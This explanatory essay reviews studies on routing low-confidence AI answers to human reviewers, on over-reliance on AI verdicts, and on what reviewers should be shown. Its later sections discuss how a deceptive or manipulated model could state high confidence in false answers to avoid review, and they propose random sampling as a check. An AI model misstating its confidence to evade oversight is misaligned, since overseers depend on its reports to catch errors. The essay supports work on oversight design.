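If reviewers can examine only a limited number of cases well, they should get the ones where their review improves the result. In confidence-based routing, a team accepts the AI's answers above a confidence threshold and sends the other cases to people, which is the same rule used for abstention. Routing works if the combined answers from the AI and people are better than the AI's alone.

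### When routing improves the result

Suppose a team sends a share s of its cases to people. On those cases people are right with probability h, and the AI would have been right with probability a. The accuracy of the final answers is then

accuracy = AI's accuracy on all cases + s × (h − a)

Sending cases to human reviewers helps only if the reviewers are more accurate than the AI on those cases. This can be true even when people are less accurate than the AI overall, provided that the AI's confidence can be used to identify cases where it does unusually badly and that people don't find the same cases just as hard.

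Accuracy leaves out the reviewer's time. If a review costs C and a wrong final answer costs L, sending a case to a person pays when

(h − a) × L > C

This is the cost-loss rule for a reviewer who sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### The DeepMind fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences that the company's chatbot had written in late 2023 and early 2024. A fact-checking AI built on Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the web and judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. They also had 475 people judge the sentences without AI help, about five or six people per sentence, and took the majority verdict. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers.

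| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Pooled human ratings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The first row follows from the other two. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy was only 11 points lower on the doubtful sentences than on the rest, while the AI's was 32 points lower. The doubtful sentences were 280 of the 1,918 (14.6%), so sending them to people adds 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points. This raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more right answers.

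The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, but routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds. The gain also took a lot of human time. People rated about 25 sentences an hour, so 5.5 ratings take 13 minutes. With h − a at 0.108, routing was worth that time only if avoiding a wrong verdict was worth more than 13/0.108 minutes of rating, or about two hours. Doubtful sentences probably take longer than average to rate, which would raise that figure.

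### Evidence without a verdict

The next question was what people should see when they receive a doubtful sentence. They were already more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so its help could easily have made them worse. Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments side by side, with about 72 people in each. One group saw nothing from the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. These are the results for individual ratings of the 280 sentences, with the last figure calculated from the others in its row:

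| What people saw | All 280 | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

When the AI's verdict was right, the quotations helped people, and adding its reasoning and verdict helped more. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no harm, but adding the reasoning and verdict did a great deal of harm. The likely reason for the difference is that a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Selecting the quotations seems to have mattered too, since people who saw only the raw search results did no better than people without help. People who saw the AI argue for both verdicts did no better either.

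Showing the AI's confidence didn't prevent over-reliance. When people saw the verdict and the confidence without any evidence, they did significantly worse than unassisted people on sentences that the AI got wrong. With the verdict alone, the drop was not statistically significant. The confidence appeared as a word and a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)", so people followed the AI too often even though the displayed confidence was low. The percentage also couldn't help them much in choosing which verdicts to follow, because it was between 50% and 62% for all 280 sentences.

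People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on the cases it got wrong than people without help, even though they had been told in the instructions that it could make mistakes. The same happened in a follow-up experiment where people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

The advantage of showing evidence alone could have been luck. It was the only one of nine forms of help that beat no help, and with nine comparisons, the chance of at least one looking this good by accident is roughly one in five. A further experiment with 264 people gave it more support. Their pooled ratings were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, 24 points better than the AI, which adds 0.146 × 24 = 3.5 points to the total. Jain and colleagues report a final accuracy of 91.3%. But this experiment included people who had taken part in the earlier ones, and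 their experience affected the results.

### What practice did to the benefit

In a later wave, the same pool of people had more practice at fact-checking. Without help, individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. Jain and colleagues again sent them the doubtful sentences and pooled their ratings:

| What practised people saw | Accuracy with routing |
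|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Everything, including confidence | 88.9% |

Routing cases to human reviewers still gave higher accuracy than the AI's 87.7%, but showing reviewers evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The fullest display lowered individual reviewers' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

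This casts some doubt on the 91.3% figure. The individuals in that experiment, who saw evidence, were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences. People who had practice but saw no AI output were right on 74.1%. Much of the apparent benefit of evidence may therefore have come from practice. But the waves also differed in other ways, including the number of ratings per sentence, and the less able raters may have dropped out. Still, a team that finds a display helpful for new reviewers should test it again once those reviewers have experience, by having some of them work without it for a while.

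### Why the gain nearly disappeared on other tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 questions on facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception, including cases where people had to judge whether an AI was acting suspiciously. They left 300 questions out of the routing test because the AI, GPT-5-mini, got nearly all of them right. On the 952 test questions, routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which is too few to distinguish from luck.

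| | DeepMind study | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy overall | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Pooled human accuracy overall | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Pooled human accuracy on those cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

People in this study were no better than the AI on its least confident questions, so sending those questions to them could achieve little. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy above the AI's by at most 8.9 percentage points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception questions, it had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing.

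The type of task probably explains much of the difference. An ordinary person can look up whether a sentence about lakes is true, but can't easily look up the answer to a graduate-level science question designed to resist web searches. Xu and colleagues also report that routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on the fact-finding questions, which most resemble DeepMind's task. This is the same 1.6-point gain, but it amounts to only three questions out of 180.

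Neither result shows how much people could add to today's strongest models, because both models are old by current standards. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and GPT-5-mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2025.

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. People mostly adopted correct answers that the team could have taken directly from the AI. They also tended to favour the first answer, even when the second was right.

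The second kind of help was subtask delegation. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. People then answered the ones where its confidence was below 80%, and the AI combined the answers into a final one. The pooled results improved by 10 percentage points on fact-finding, 25 on long documents and 18 on very hard academic questions, but these gains amount to two, four and two questions. On deception, the method got none of the 17 questions right. The AI's smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who answers only the questions an AI selects can't catch a problem that those questions leave out.

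### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

If the gain was small only because people were much less accurate than the AI, routing should help more where the two are about equally accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 people and 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, using tasks they chose because models found them hard. Pooled human answers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an Anthropic Sonnet model. On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0% accuracy.

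On average, actual routing achieved none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Confidence was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet, but low confidence shows only that the AI may be wrong. Good routing also depends on whether the person is right. Only the AI was right on 15.5% of the questions, so a router that can't distinguish these from the 12.7% that only the person got right loses about as much as it gains.

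Help from the AI made people's answers less useful for correcting it. Some people saw up to three candidate answers, in random order and without confidence figures. Others worked through subtasks, most of which the AI had already filled in.

| What people worked with | Right when the AI was wrong, without help | With help | Change when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
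| Subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

On unsafe plans for AI agents, people's pooled accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that measured only that would have missed the drop. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences. On one set of deception questions, when the AI's leading answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though seeing it should have made the correction easier.

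### How people respond at each level of confidence

A team could choose its routing threshold more precisely if it knew how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) measured this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with 1,501 Americans. Each person judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and saw beside each statement a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that it was true. They could search the web and earned money for right answers.

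Agarwal and colleagues write V(x) for the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the probability x. Someone who simply follows the AI answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so she is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The team should send her a statement when V(x) is larger than that. Some estimated values are:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | People's accuracy, V(x) |
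|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a statement a 33% to 69% chance of being true, and worse outside that range. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance than when it gave 50%, but they still overruled the AI too often when it was confident.

The cause was mainly people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise people's accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting them to weight the AI's probability properly would add only 0.1. If so, a display that persuades people that the AI is reliable addresses the smaller problem. Professional reviewers may differ, since earlier research found that radiologists judged their own information roughly correctly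 but gave the AI's too little weight.

In a second stage, about 2,000 other people worked under five arrangements:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's probability for each statement | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of these statements that are true | 74.7% |
| People | AI's probability for each statement | 72.3% |
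| People | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The best arrangement lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the rest to people. Also showing those people the AI's probability raises accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Routing has already used most of the information in the probability, because people see only the cases where the AI is unsure. When people had to decide every case, showing them the probability raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

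People who saw no individual probabilities still learned a useful base rate, that 57% of the statements they received were true.

### What to show with a doubtful case

If seeing the AI's confidence again adds little, the reviewer needs information that the confidence doesn't contain. Quotations provided this in the DeepMind study, at least for less practised people, and explanations may provide it on other tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared several kinds of help on logic questions from the American law school entrance test. People who saw a language model's explanation beside its answer were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for the answer-only group. On visual puzzles, explanations made no significant difference.

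The AI was right on 60% of these logic questions, almost exactly as often as DeepMind's AI was on the doubtful sentences, where seeing its reasoning and verdicts misled people. Accuracy therefore can't explain the different results. They may differ because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but has to trust that the AI read the web pages it summarizes correctly. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating.

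A reviewer of AI-written code can't avoid seeing the AI's answer, because the answer is the code. But if a second AI checks the change, the display could show which tests it ran, what they returned and the relevant lines of documentation, without a verdict such as "this looks safe". The reviewer could open the second AI's verdict after recording her own. Shi and colleagues suggest trying both showing evidence without a verdict and asking for the human's judgement before showing any advice, particularly on answers where the AI is confident and wrong.

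### What remains as AI overtakes reviewers

Having people decide every case with the AI's help is the first arrangement to lose its purpose. It was already slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone in the fact-checking experiment. Routing can last longer, because people need to beat the AI only on some identifiable group of cases, but that group shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated by how much, using 5,000 of their statements and the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol with web search:

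| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements to send to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from sending them | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

If people decided every statement after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points worse than leaving them out.

These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, since no new participants took part. The estimates also rely on the statements' official labels. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases where GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the label and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, the model's real error rate is nearer 5% than 14%, and some of people's remaining advantage may come from matching bad labels.

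A gain of 0.4 points can still be worth having. It comes entirely from the 13.9% of statements that people receive, so they are about 3 points more accurate than the AI on those statements. By the rule above, a review is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about 35 times as much as the review. People took about 47 seconds per statement, so a review is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about half an hour.

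The argument for showing reviewers the evidence assumes that they can draw a better conclusion from it than the AI did, so it weakens along with the argument for sending them cases. DeepMind's practised raters could do this on the doubtful sentences, but they were compared with an older AI.

### Cases where the AI's confidence can't be trusted

Confidence-based routing never sends people the AI's confident mistakes. DeepMind's AI got 236 sentences wrong. About 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people, and the other 125 were accepted without review. More than half of the errors therefore never reached reviewers, so a better display could not have helped them catch those errors.

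The gap matters most when a model may be misleading its overseers or an attacker has manipulated it, since such a model can state high confidence in a false answer. Deception was also the category in which GPT-5-mini's confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people may be relatively helpful with deception. Xu and colleagues found that people noticed attempts at social manipulation and everyday signs of fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. In Shi and colleagues' tests, deception also had a relatively large share of questions that only people got right.

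A team could have a second AI review the confident answers instead, but two models tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and a Gemini model, and 0.41 between the errors of a person and a model. If a team could always choose correctly between two answers, pairing the two models would have given 74.9% accuracy, and pairing a model with people would have given 78% to 79%. People supply information that another model doesn't, but nobody has found a reliable rule for using it.

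In a post about the DeepMind work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues give a different reason for keeping people involved. They argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so however capable AI becomes, it will still need people to say what they want. A reader replied that people's answers change with wording and context, and that an AI able to predict a review committee's decision would make the meeting unnecessary. But the team would still need to hold some meetings to check the predictions, because the AI's confidence in them could also be wrong.

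To catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, a team has to choose some cases for review without using the AI's confidence. It can send reviewers every action with serious consequences and a random sample of everything else. The AI can't lower a case's chance of being sampled by stating high confidence.

People can help find the AI's mistakes in such a sample even when they are less accurate than the AI. Suppose DeepMind's team had checked 5% of the 1,638 accepted sentences, or 82. The AI would be wrong on about 6 of them and the pooled raters on about 15. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 19 sentences, and the AI would be wrong on 5 of those. Adopting the raters' verdicts would correct those 5 answers but make 14 correct ones wrong. An expert who reviewed only the 19 disagreements could find 5 of the AI's 6 mistakes by examining less than a quarter of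 the sample.
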